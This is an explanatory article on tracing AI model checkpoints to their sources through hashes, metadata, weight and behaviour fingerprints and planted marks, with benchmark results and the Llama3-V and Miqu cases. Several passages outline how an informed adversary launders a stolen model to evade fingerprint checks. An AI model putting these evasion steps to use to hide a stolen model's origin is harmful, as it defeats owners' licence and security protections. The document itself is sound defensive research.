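# Identifying AI model checkpoints after ordinary reuse and after deliberate laundering

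## What is checkpoint identification, and how do ordinary reuse and deliberate laundering differ as threats?

Checkpoint identification means determining whether one AI model descends from another. The models behind today's chatbots consist mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how a model turns an input into an output. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point during training or later adaptation. Anyone who has the files can run the model, alter it and publish the result under another name.

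*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations in which owners want to trace their weights. A private model may leak through an employee or a break-in, and strangers start to distribute it. Or a developer publishes a model under a licence that requires credit or forbids commercial use, and someone makes small changes and ignores the terms. Security teams also need to trace weights, because a flaw in one checkpoint may also be present in models built from it.

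*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field with its own benchmark, defines a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, and with them its behaviour. A source model and all its derivatives form a lineage. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, gives its annotators a similar rule. A model is a derivative if it was made by further training, compressing or merging another model's weights, but not if it only shares the other's architecture or code. *SoK* does not specify how large a "substantial" portion is. For a model merged from several parents, or retrained for a very long time, descent is a question of degree.

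Lineages can be large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One family, which grew from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. Of the IBM model's eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes, which are models trained further on a smaller dataset, and thirteen were quantizations, which are copies that store each weight at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The map relies on tags that uploaders filled in themselves, so it shows reuse by people who declared their source.

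That sort of reuse produces benign drift, which means changes people make to a checkpoint without trying to hide its origin. Deliberate laundering means changing a checkpoint, or how it is served to users, to hide its origin while keeping it useful. The same operation can belong to either category. For example, a hobbyist may quantize a model to fit it on a laptop, while a thief may quantize it hoping to damage whatever would identify it.

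### Four kinds of identifier

The most exact identifier is a file hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if the file is altered in any way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard that lists the hash of every file in a release, from the weights to the configuration, and puts one digital signature over the whole list. If the check passes, the recipient has exactly the files that the publisher signed, but a failure shows only that something may have changed or that the source is untrusted. A quantized copy fails the check in the same way as an unrelated model, so a hash can identify exact copies but not derivatives. Sharif adds, in an individual Internet-Draft (a proposal to the body that sets internet standards), that such signatures cover stored files and not a running model's outputs.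 Hashing also requires access to the files, which someone who can only chat with a suspect model doesn't have.

Metadata is the information that accompanies the weights: the licence, a tag that names the parent model, and the model card, in which the publisher describes the model. Much of it is missing. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67.04% of the models they mapped. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, started from 2.94 million public records on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and generated a machine-readable inventory for each. The fields that the inventory format requires were always present, but those that describe the model itself, such as its limitations, were often weak or empty. Some metadata is lost by accident. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using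 Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that the configuration field that should name the parent model often holds a folder path from the uploader's computer. Metadata is also easy to falsify. Sharif notes that the two common formats for recording lineage provide no cryptographic verification.

A fingerprint is a feature that a model has without anyone adding it, and that an examiner can extract and compare with another model's. What the examiner can extract depends on their access to the suspect model. With white-box access, the examiner can read the model's weights and compare them directly (one method uses the spread of the attention weights in each layer), or compare the activations inside the network as it processes a text. With black-box access, the examiner can only send queries and read the answers, so they compare answers over a set of questions, or search beforehand for strange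 prompts to which only models of one lineage give a particular reply. White-box methods suit models that anyone can download, but black-box methods are usually the only option for a model behind a commercial service.

A planted mark is an identifier that the owner deliberately adds to the model before release, for instance by training it to answer a secret prompt with a secret phrase. Planting a mark takes computation, may slightly harm the model, and comes too late for any model already in circulation. Papers use different terms for these marks. Shao and colleagues call them watermarks and reserve "fingerprint" for features that are already there. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" for both, calling planted ones "invasive" and the others "intrinsic". A claim that a fingerprint survives fine-tuning may therefore concern either a natural property of the weights or a planted mark.

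### Extract and verify

Shao and colleagues reduce every fingerprinting method to two functions:

Extract(source model) → fingerprint

Verify(suspect model, fingerprint) → 1 or 0

Extract turns the source model into a compact description. Verify checks the suspect model for a similar description and returns 1 if there is one, usually by comparing a similarity score with a threshold. For a fingerprint made of prompts with expected replies, the score is the share of prompts on which the suspect's reply matches closely enough. The owner must first embed a planted mark, but verification then works in much the same way.

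An identification method has to balance two competing requirements, which *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper that proposes its own fingerprint, calls robustness and uniqueness. Robustness means that a derivative keeps a high similarity to its source after changes, and uniqueness means that an independently trained model does not show a high similarity to that source. A procedure that returned a similarity of 1 for every model would be perfectly robust but could not distinguish derivatives from unrelated models. A detection rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. A common way to report both is the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of real derivatives caught when the threshold wrongly flags one unrelated model in a hundred.

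*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive a threshold from a tolerated error rate. The planted mark is a tendency to arrange conclusions in one of several private sentence structures when answering questions in one domain, such as mathematics. To verify it, the owner asks 100 fresh questions and counts the answers that show such a structure. Tests on unmarked models gave an upper estimate of 2.95% for chance matches, so an innocent model should produce about three. The owner accepts at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing an innocent model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a count can stray from its expected value, then gives a safety margin of √(100/2 × ln 1000), or about 18.6. Adding this to 2.95 and rounding up gives 22, so the owner claims the model only if more than 22 answers match. The guarantee holds only if the answers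 are independent of each other and the unmarked models in the test resemble those the owner will meet later.

### Two cases from 2024

Llama3-V was a model for images and text that a group including two Stanford undergraduates released in 2024. Its architecture and configuration files matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, except for variable names. By the definition above, this shows only that code was copied. The MiniCPM developers then examined the checkpoint and posted their findings in a Hugging Face thread. After they renamed its parameters, the checkpoint ran correctly with their own code. They also tested it on 1,000 images of characters from ancient bamboo slips, which they had scanned and labelled themselves and never released. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same reading for 87% of the images, while the overlap between other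 pairs of models was zero. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, of which 182 coincided.

Copying code does not transfer the ability to read private images, so the bamboo test is much stronger evidence than the matching files. It worked as an improvised black-box fingerprint, and a good one, because no independent developer could have trained on those images. The team also added random noise to MiniCPM's weights and got a model with nearly the same results as Llama3-V, which led them to ask whether Llama3-V was such a noised copy. If it was, the noise would have defeated file-hash matching while barely changing the model's behaviour. It remains unknown whether anyone added noise to hide the model's origin. The students apologised on 3 June, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). South China Morning Post's *Stanford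 University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* quotes them as conceding only that "our architecture is very similar". Xu and colleagues record that the Llama3-V team withdrew the model.

The other case began with a leak. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that on or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unexplained model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The public clues to its origin were its prompt format, which matched that of models from the French AI company Mistral, and its name, which people guessed stood for "Mistral quantized". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mensch did not explain in that statement what part, if any, the watermark played in identifying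 the model, so the case is weak evidence that planted marks work in practice.

Ordinary users' next changes to the leaked model are an example of benign drift. Participants in the Hugging Face thread *Might consider attribution* mention that people had already converted the compressed weights back to 16-bit precision several times. For *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, the user wolfram took one of these conversions, stacked three overlapping 40-layer blocks from it into a 120-layer model, and published compressed versions. The model page openly credits Mistral, the leaked upload and the 16-bit conversion, but its structured family tree names only the conversion as the base model, two steps short of Mistral. An automated tracker that relied on hashes and parent tags would therefore have failed to trace the model to Mistral. A weight comparison that matched layer 50 with layer 50 would also have failed,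 because the stacking had moved the layers.

### The two threat models

Neither case involved an adaptive adversary, someone who studies an identification method and chooses changes to the model to defeat it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who holds the weights of a marked model and offers it to the public as a service, while the owner can only send queries. The adversary knows the published method well enough to run it and can freely inspect and change the weights, but doesn't know the random choices the owner made when creating the marks. Sun and colleagues assume a similar adversary, who may know the general design of the mark but not the private sentence structures or the questions the owner holds back for verification.

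| | Benign drift | Deliberate laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A smaller, cheaper or more specialised model | A useful model that its owner cannot identify |
| Knowledge | No interest in how identification works | Up to full knowledge of the method, without the secret key |
| Access | The weights | The weights, and often the service through which others query the model |
| Budget | Whatever the task justifies | Anything below the value of the stolen model |
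| Usefulness | The reason for the change | A limit on the change |

The usefulness condition in the last row matters because a thief gains little from an evasion that ruins the model. Without it, the adversary could replace the weights with random numbers and evade every published method. Nasery and colleagues therefore measure usefulness as the model's average accuracy, relative to the original, on four standard tests that range from trivia to graduate-level science.

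The mathematics comes from research on image recognition. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish two quantities that are both often called robustness. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over disturbances such as blur, snow or compression, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst small disturbance an opponent could tailor to that classifier.

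The same division carries over to checkpoints. Let *t* stand for a change to the source model, which may be a single step or a whole chain such as quantizing, converting back and merging. Let *d*(*t*) be the probability that Verify still returns 1 afterwards, at a threshold fixed in advance by the tolerated false-alarm rate. Let *p*(*t*) be the share of ordinary reuse that consists of *t*. Then

robustness to benign drift = the sum of *p*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) over all ordinary changes *t*

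robustness to laundering = the lowest *d*(*t*) over all changes *t* that cost at most *B* and leave usefulness at or above *U*

where *B* is the adversary's budget and *U* the floor below which the model is no longer worth having. Since the adversary does not know the secret key, *d*(*t*) is an average over the keys that the owner might have chosen. A method with a well-hidden key can in this way keep a high *d*(*t*) against someone who knows everything else about it.

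Suppose a method recognises every derivative except those that have undergone one particular change. The change is easy to apply, does not harm the model, and makes up 1% of ordinary reuse. Robustness to benign drift is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 99%. The adversary will choose that change, so robustness to laundering is 0%. A larger sample of ordinary derivatives would not narrow this gap, because measurement error does not cause it. If the change made up only 0.1% of ordinary reuse, robustness to benign drift would rise to 99.9%, but robustness to laundering would still be 0%.

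Something close to this has happened in both fields. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had bypassed still gave substantial protection against common disturbances. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes identifying a model by the internal directions that correspond to its refusals of harmful requests. Similarity scores stayed high after quantization, fine-tuning and merging, but the paper acknowledges that the method is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. Such an attack is an obvious first choice for an adversary. The same weakness can also appear in a small share of benign drift, because some people remove refusals for reasons unrelated to provenance.

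The two measures also need different evidence. Researchers can estimate robustness to benign drift from a representative sample of the changes people make, but the result depends on the mix of changes. Among the direct children of IBM's Granite model, a method that recognised all thirteen quantizations and none of the five fine-tunes would score 13/18, or 72%. The same method would look nearly worthless in a family made up mostly of fine-tunes. No sample can establish robustness to laundering. Each change that researchers try can lower the known minimum but never raise it, so passed tests give only an upper limit on robustness, and the true figure may be far lower. A guarantee requires an argument that covers every change within a launderer's means. Weaker assurance can come from capable people trying hard to break the method and failing.

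A method that is robust to laundering is also robust to drift from ordinary reuse, as long as the adversary can make every change that ordinary users make and those changes leave the model useful. The method's minimum performance under laundering then cannot exceed its average performance under ordinary reuse.

### From the careless copier to the well-funded adversary

Copiers vary in how hard they try to avoid identification, and most of that range falls well short of the worst case. A careless copier uploads someone else's model without credit, perhaps after quantizing it, and does nothing to prevent identification. If the files are unchanged, a hash is enough to identify the model. If they have changed, a fingerprint that works well under benign drift should be enough, because this copier makes the same kinds of changes as everyone else. A missing parent tag is not evidence of wrongdoing,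 because honest uploaders often leave it out.

A more determined copier renames the parameters, rewrites the model card and trains the model a little on public data. Llama3-V roughly fits this description, whatever its makers intended. In many technical papers, the attacker is this kind of copier. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which presents a method for planting marks, considers attackers who quantize the marked model or fine-tune it on two public datasets, Alpaca and ChatDoctor, and finds that most marks survive. These attackers have a hostile motive, but they make the same changes as ordinary users and don't choose them to target the mark. Such results are good evidence about whether marks survive light retraining, but they provide very little evidence about attackers who have read the paper and know how the method works.

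An informed adversary knows the method but not the key. This person can plant their own marks in a spare copy, try changes until the marks stop responding, and then apply the successful change to the stolen model. Such rehearsal takes more skill than money. Knowing the method also widens the choice of changes. An adversary who runs the service can alter the model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. One who has to publish the weights can use function-preserving changes, which alter the weights but leave every output the same. Nasery and colleagues gave their adversary this knowledge and control over a hosted model, and it evaded verification almost completely on most of the ten schemes they attacked.

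Nasery and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot run another model of equal quality to produce or rephrase the answers, because someone who could would have little reason to steal. A well-funded adversary is less likely to fit that assumption. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* points out that long further training, or pruning that removes whole structures from the network, can substantially change the features that weight comparisons rely on. As the budget *B* in the formula rises, the minimum can only fall or stay level. Robustness to laundering is therefore better thought of as a curve than as a single number, with one value for each budget and each floor on usefulness. For most commercial models, the budget is naturally capped at the price of building an equivalent model honestly. That cap is less help where money could not buy an equivalent, for example because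 the original developer trained on data that nobody else can obtain.

The most extreme form of laundering is distillation, in which the adversary trains a new model on the stolen model's outputs, copying its behaviour but none of its weights. Researchers disagree about whether the new model counts as a derivative. Shao and colleagues' rule places it outside the lineage because it inherits no parameters, which also leaves a white-box comparison of weights with nothing to detect. Sun and colleagues treat distilled models as derived, and test whether their mark passes from teacher to student. An owner who cares about licence terms on copied files can leave distillation out of the set of changes over which the minimum is taken, but one who worries about a dangerous ability spreading probably has to include it.

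## Which identifiers survive fine-tuning, quantization, conversion and merging?

Fine-tuning, quantization, conversion and merging all change a file's hash, and metadata survives only if someone copies it to the new file. Comparing weights still works after nearly all of these changes, but comparing a model's answers often fails. These differences depend on what each change does to the numbers in the file.

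### What each change does to the weights

Imagine a model with only four weights: 0.731, −0.412, 0.055 and 0.298. Rounding them to steps of 0.1 gives 0.7, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The file now has different contents and therefore a new hash, and nothing in the new hash reveals how small the change was. Cosine similarity does register this. It treats each set of weights as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. To compute it, one multiplies the weights pair by pair, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

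(0.731 × 0.7 + 0.412 × 0.4 + 0.055 × 0.1 + 0.298 × 0.3) / (0.892 × 0.866) ≈ 0.998

A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The third weight nearly doubled, but it was so small that the change hardly affects the angle. Two unrelated models could easily score high by chance when only four weights are compared, but with a million weights scattered around zero, chance typically produces a cosine about 0.001 above or below zero, so a value near 1 is very hard to explain without shared ancestry.

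Format conversion moves the weights into another kind of file, for example from safetensors, the usual format on Hugging Face, to GGUF, a format for running models on home computers. The file's hash changes even if every number stays the same. In *modelDNA*, which presents a tool that compares models from samples of their weights, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out that conversion can also rearrange the numbers. For Llama-type models, the converter reorders rows of the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly the model links each word to the others. Unless the examiner reverses the reordering, a pair-by-pair comparison will match most weights in those matrices with the wrong counterparts, even though nobody tried to hide anything.

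Quantization works like the rounding above, but with a separate scale for each small block of weights. A 4-bit copy has only 16 levels per block. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B with its 16-bit original and found a cosine similarity of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool needed to read only 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file.

Full fine-tuning continues training, so it can change every weight, but usually only slightly. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent. That corresponds to a change about 2% as large as the weights, compared with about 6% for the 4-bit copy of Mistral. Identifying the parent is easier than identifying how it was modified. The tool named the right parent for Nous-Hermes but classified the model as a quantized copy, and it may label a heavily quantized copy as a fine-tune.

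Low-rank fine-tuning, usually LoRA, freezes the original matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Some users publish only *B* and *A*, which work only with the parent's unchanged file. Others add *BA* to *W* and publish the result. Nearly every entry may then differ slightly from the parent's, and the file's hash changes, but cosine similarity to the parent's matrix usually stays very high.

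A simple cosine comparison of weights is less reliable after long retraining. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists scores for six descendants of Llama-2-7B. The cosine was about 0.998 after training on 5 million and 370 million tokens (word fragments), but 0.025 after 1.8 billion and 0.010 after 700 billion. The amount of training can't fully explain the drop at 1.8 billion tokens, because HuRef, a method that compares combinations of weight matrices built to withstand rearrangement, still gave that model 0.9994. A more likely cause is that the weights were no longer aligned. For example, if a developer adds one entry to the vocabulary, everything stored after it may shift, and a simple comparison then pairs the wrong weights. HuRef's score fell to about 0.23 at 700 billion tokens, so very long training can also weaken identifiers that withstand rearrangement.

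The cosine between two models' weights survives unstructured pruning but not structured pruning. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, generally the ones that matter least. If the weights follow a bell curve, zeroing the smaller half of them leaves a cosine of about 0.96 with the original, because small weights contribute little to the length of the weight vector. The three unstructured examples that Zhang and colleagues list score between 0.956 and 0.962. Structured pruning removes whole rows or layers, which changes the shapes of the matrices so that they no longer line up with the originals. All six structurally pruned Llama models in the same comparison have a cosine of 0.0000.

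Merging averages the weights of several models, which are nearly always fine-tunes of the same base, so a merged model stays close to all its parents. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint based on attention patterns, reports a cosine similarity of about 0.999 between one merged model and each of its three parents.

Merging is close to simple averaging, so an examiner can sometimes work out the recipe. Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the shared base from each model to isolate what each fine-tune changed, then find the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose creator had published the recipe, they recovered how the proportions varied from layer to layer in the attention matrices, with a correlation of 0.999. The method needs a list of possible parents and rejects merges that change the number of layers. The tool's ordinary scan returned "no match" for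 SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. A layer-by-layer comparison would have failed on the stacked version of the leaked Mistral model for the same reason.

### How metadata gets lost

None of these operations requires a record of the model's history, so a new upload names its parent only if the uploader fills in the optional tag. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to help add the missing parents by hand.

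The losses accumulate along a chain. If, for illustration, 40% of uploaders name the parent and they act independently, a model three steps from its source has a complete record with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. Even diligent uploaders can't restore a link that someone before them left out. This is why modelDNA raises a warning only if the weights contradict a parent that the uploader has named, and treats a blank field as no evidence either way.

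### Two fingerprints that don't need matching weights

The Parameter Distribution Fingerprint (PDF) reduces each attention matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average. A 48-layer model gives a curve of 48 points for each type of attention matrix. The examiner rescales the curves so that only their shape counts, then calculates the correlation between the suspect's curves and the source's.

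Small changes to the weights hardly affect such a curve. If fine-tuning or rounding adds an unrelated change one tenth as large as the typical weight, the standard deviation grows by about 0.5% (a factor of √(1 + 0.1²)). The standard deviation also doesn't depend on the order of the weights within a matrix, so the row reordering in GGUF conversion doesn't affect PDF.

Compressing so much makes unrelated models look somewhat alike. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated pairs usually have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 and derived pairs above 0.9. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party was able to rerun it. A correlation of 0.927 is above the usual range for unrelated models, but one high correlation doesn't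 rule out that two developers made similar design choices.

REEF, whose name stands for Representation Encoding Fingerprints, looks at what happens inside the models as they run. The examiner feeds the same texts to both and records the activations, the intermediate numbers that a layer produces. These numbers can't be compared one by one, because the two networks may differ in width or keep the same information in different places. REEF instead measures whether the texts form the same pattern in both models, with the same texts close together and the same texts far apart. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two models' activations, with one row per text and each column shifted to average zero. In its basic form, the measure is

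similarity = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and mathematicians call it centered kernel alignment.

REEF's scores stay high where the plain cosine drops sharply. Zhang and colleagues report scores of at least 0.994 for all six retrained Llama models, including the one trained on 700 billion further tokens, and at least 0.92 for the structurally pruned ones. But independently trained models also place similar texts close together, because they learn from similar language. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes REEF flag too many unrelated models. A fair test therefore has to include many unrelated models as well as derivatives.

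### LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues built such a test, LeaFBench, as part of their survey. It covers seven base models (Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama-1.1B) and their derivatives, for a total of 149 model instances. Of these, 65 are checkpoints from Hugging Face and 84 are instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) running under different settings.

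The benchmark covers 13 techniques. Six change the weights: instruction tuning, other fine-tuning, low-rank and similar light fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation. The other seven leave the weights unchanged: three kinds of system prompt (standing instructions to the model), different sampling settings, retrieving documents to help with an answer, and two simple manipulations (rewording the user's query and adding noise to the model's output scores). Shao and colleagues ran eight identification methods on all 1,937 pairings of 13 source models with 149 instances.

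The main score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen derivative gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
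| REEF | Activations on the same texts | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How the training signal reacts to small disturbances | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Replies to prompts optimised on the source model | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | Statistical distribution of the answers | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers to hand-written probing questions | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | Average meaning of the answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

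The first four methods need white-box access, while the last four need only black-box access. PDF finds nearly every derivative at a tolerable false-alarm rate, while the best black-box method misses almost two thirds. AUC alone can mislead, since TRAP has the highest AUC of the black-box methods but catches the fewest derivatives when false alarms have to be rare.

More than half of the instances are no test at all for a method that reads weights, because a system prompt doesn't alter the file. The AUCs for techniques that do change the weights are therefore more informative:

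| Method | Instruction tuning | Other fine-tuning | Light fine-tuning | Quantization | Merging | "Distillation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 0.991 | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| Gradient | 0.888 | 0.731 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.886 |
| TRAP | 0.757 | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.567 |
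| MET | 0.725 | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| LLMmap | 0.682 | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| SEF | 0.631 | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.516 |

PDF and HuRef keep their near-perfect scores on real derivatives made by users, so their good overall results don't depend on the easy cases. Black-box methods, however, often do little better than chance after ordinary fine-tuning.

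The last column measures whether a method can trace a distilled model to the model whose weights it inherited. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for instance, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own larger model, R1. LeaFBench counts Qwen, not R1, as the correct source. The perfect scores in that column therefore show that weight fingerprints survive another form of fine-tuning, but not that they can trace a model to the one whose outputs it was trained on.

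The benchmark also contains no pruned models and only nine merges and nine quantized checkpoints. Still, smaller tests gave similar results. Bin Adil and Aamir found the right parent for all 13 derivatives they scored and had no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. A true false-alarm rate of nearly 3% could still produce no false alarms in that many pairs by chance.

### Why answers reveal less than weights

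Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers, and it can do so while barely changing the weights. A method that compares answers therefore relies on what the user meant to change. Chatbots from different companies also often give similar answers to the same question, and most models choose their words partly at random.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. A neural network consists of many small units of the form *Y* = *f*(*WX* + *K*), where *X* is the input, *W* a weight, *K* a constant and *f* a function that bends or flattens the result. Where *f* flattens the result, different weights can produce nearly the same output. The slope d*Y*/d*X*, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the input, contains *W* as a direct factor. Under the paper's approximations, the slope carries more than four times as much information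 about *W* as the output does, where information means how precisely *W* could be estimated. The proof covers a single unit with one weight, so it motivates a method for whole language models but doesn't guarantee that the method will work.

The method, called ZeroPrint, estimates slopes because they can't be read directly through a chat interface. It replaces words in a prompt with words of similar meaning, measures how the answers shift, and uses the pattern of shifts as the fingerprint.

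Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, refine this idea. They take the opening words of four programming tasks and make four misspelled versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters. Both models answer every version ten times, for a total of 200 answers per model. A separate program turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the examiner calculates how each misspelling moved the average answer. This gives 16 changes per model. The score is

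τ = average over all 16 misspellings of (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)

where *r*ᵢ is the source model's change for misspelling *i*, rescaled to a standard length, *s*ᵢ is the suspect's, and *r̄* and *s̄* are the two models' average changes. Subtracting the averages removes whatever a model does in response to any misspelling and leaves its reaction to each particular one. The score is high if the same misspelling pushes both models' answers in the same direction. As a check, Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's changes so that they no longer belonged to the same misspellings, and the AUC fell to 0.494, which is pure chance.

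On LeaFBench, SetPrint reaches an AUC of 0.776 and detects 40.3% of derivatives at 1% false positives. ZeroPrint's published figures are 0.720 and 36.6%, although Han and colleagues measured a detection rate of 32.0% when they ran it themselves. LLM DNA, which first trains a classifier on labelled examples, has a higher AUC of 0.806 but detects only 29.2%. These newer methods have raised the best black-box detection rate at 1% false positives from 35.6% to 40.3%, still far below PDF's 99.2%.

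Papers on other black-box methods report much better results on their own test sets. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), LLMPrint detected between 87.5% and 96.9% of retrained and quantized derivatives of two models, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.6%. It also detected 64 of 70 merges that involved Llama-3-8B. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* describes a statistical test that found 80–90% of the derivatives in collections of more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights each. Between 90% and 95% of the test's positive results were correct.

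These figures are not directly comparable with the LeaFBench results, because the mix of derivatives and the choice of unrelated models differ, and both strongly affect the score. The choice of source also makes a large difference within LeaFBench. TRAP has an AUC of 0.889 when the source is the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, but 0.504 when it is the original version. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because instruction-tuned models answer more consistently. The design of the benchmark may contribute too, because all 84 instances with unusual settings run instruction-tuned models, so many "derivatives" of such a source are the same file with a different prompt. LLMPrint may well be better than the methods in the table, but confirming that would require testing them all on the same models.

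### Cisco's toolkit

Weight comparison has also reached practical security tools. Cisco, the network equipment company, released an open-source program in 2026 that checks whether two models share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes its two stages. In the first, the program compares the models' configuration files and classifies pairs with identical architecture as related. If this doesn't settle the matter, the second stage loads the weights and calculates five signals:

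- the geometric relations between the vectors that represent words and word fragments
- the distribution of those vectors' lengths, which reflects how often each word occurred in training
- the small normalization layers, which rescale numbers between the larger layers and change little in fine-tuning
- the overall size of the weights in each layer, as a curve from the first layer to the last
- the similarity of weights in corresponding layers.

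A weighted average of the five gives a score between 0 and 1. The program leaves the vocabulary out of this score because developers often reuse someone else's vocabulary for a model they train from scratch. For example, StableLM and Pythia share a vocabulary but no weights.

Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs, 55 related and 56 unrelated. It got four wrong. The reported precision of 98.1% and recall of 94.6% imply three missed derivatives and one false match. It recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy. The errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary before further training.

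The accuracy of 96.4% is probably somewhat optimistic. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the developers used a 111-pair benchmark to help decide how much each of the five signals counts, and they appear to have tested the kit on the same benchmark. The first stage is also questionable, because two developers may use the same architecture but train their models separately. Cisco researchers Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) state in *Models don't have passports* that a shared architecture doesn't establish provenance by itself, and they used only the score from the model weights in their study.

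In that study, Chang and colleagues tested the toolkit outside its benchmark on 22 models from NVIDIA's Nemotron series that are documented as built on Qwen weights. For each one, the toolkit picked the 15 most similar models from a catalogue of 184. On average, 20.9% of those picked were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. For Nemotron models built on Llama weights, the share was zero. The scores clearly contain information about ancestry, but a list of nearest neighbours is much weaker evidence than a direct comparison with a suspected parent.

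### How much inheritance makes a derivative?

Whether some results are errors depends on what counts as a derivative. On LeaFBench, PDF and HuRef separate derivatives from unrelated models perfectly for every source except TinyLlama, where PDF's AUC drops to 0.877 and HuRef's to 0.937. The benchmark includes one TinyLlama merge. PDF must have ranked it correctly, because it has a perfect score on merges, but HuRef's small loss on merges may well come from this model. To call that a miss, we would need to know how much of TinyLlama the merge still contains, which the benchmark's yes-or-no labels don't record.

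Whether a cosine test detects a parent model depends on how much of that model went into the merge. Suppose someone mixes 10% of model A with 90% of an unrelated model B, and the two weight vectors have equal length and are perpendicular. The cosine between the mixture and A is 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.9²), or about 0.11, and the cosine with B is about 0.99. With any reasonable threshold, the test would identify B as the parent and overlook A. Whether that is a failure depends on whether 10% counts as a "substantial portion" of A's weights. Better measurement can't settle that question, because the cosine already reflects A's small contribution correctly.

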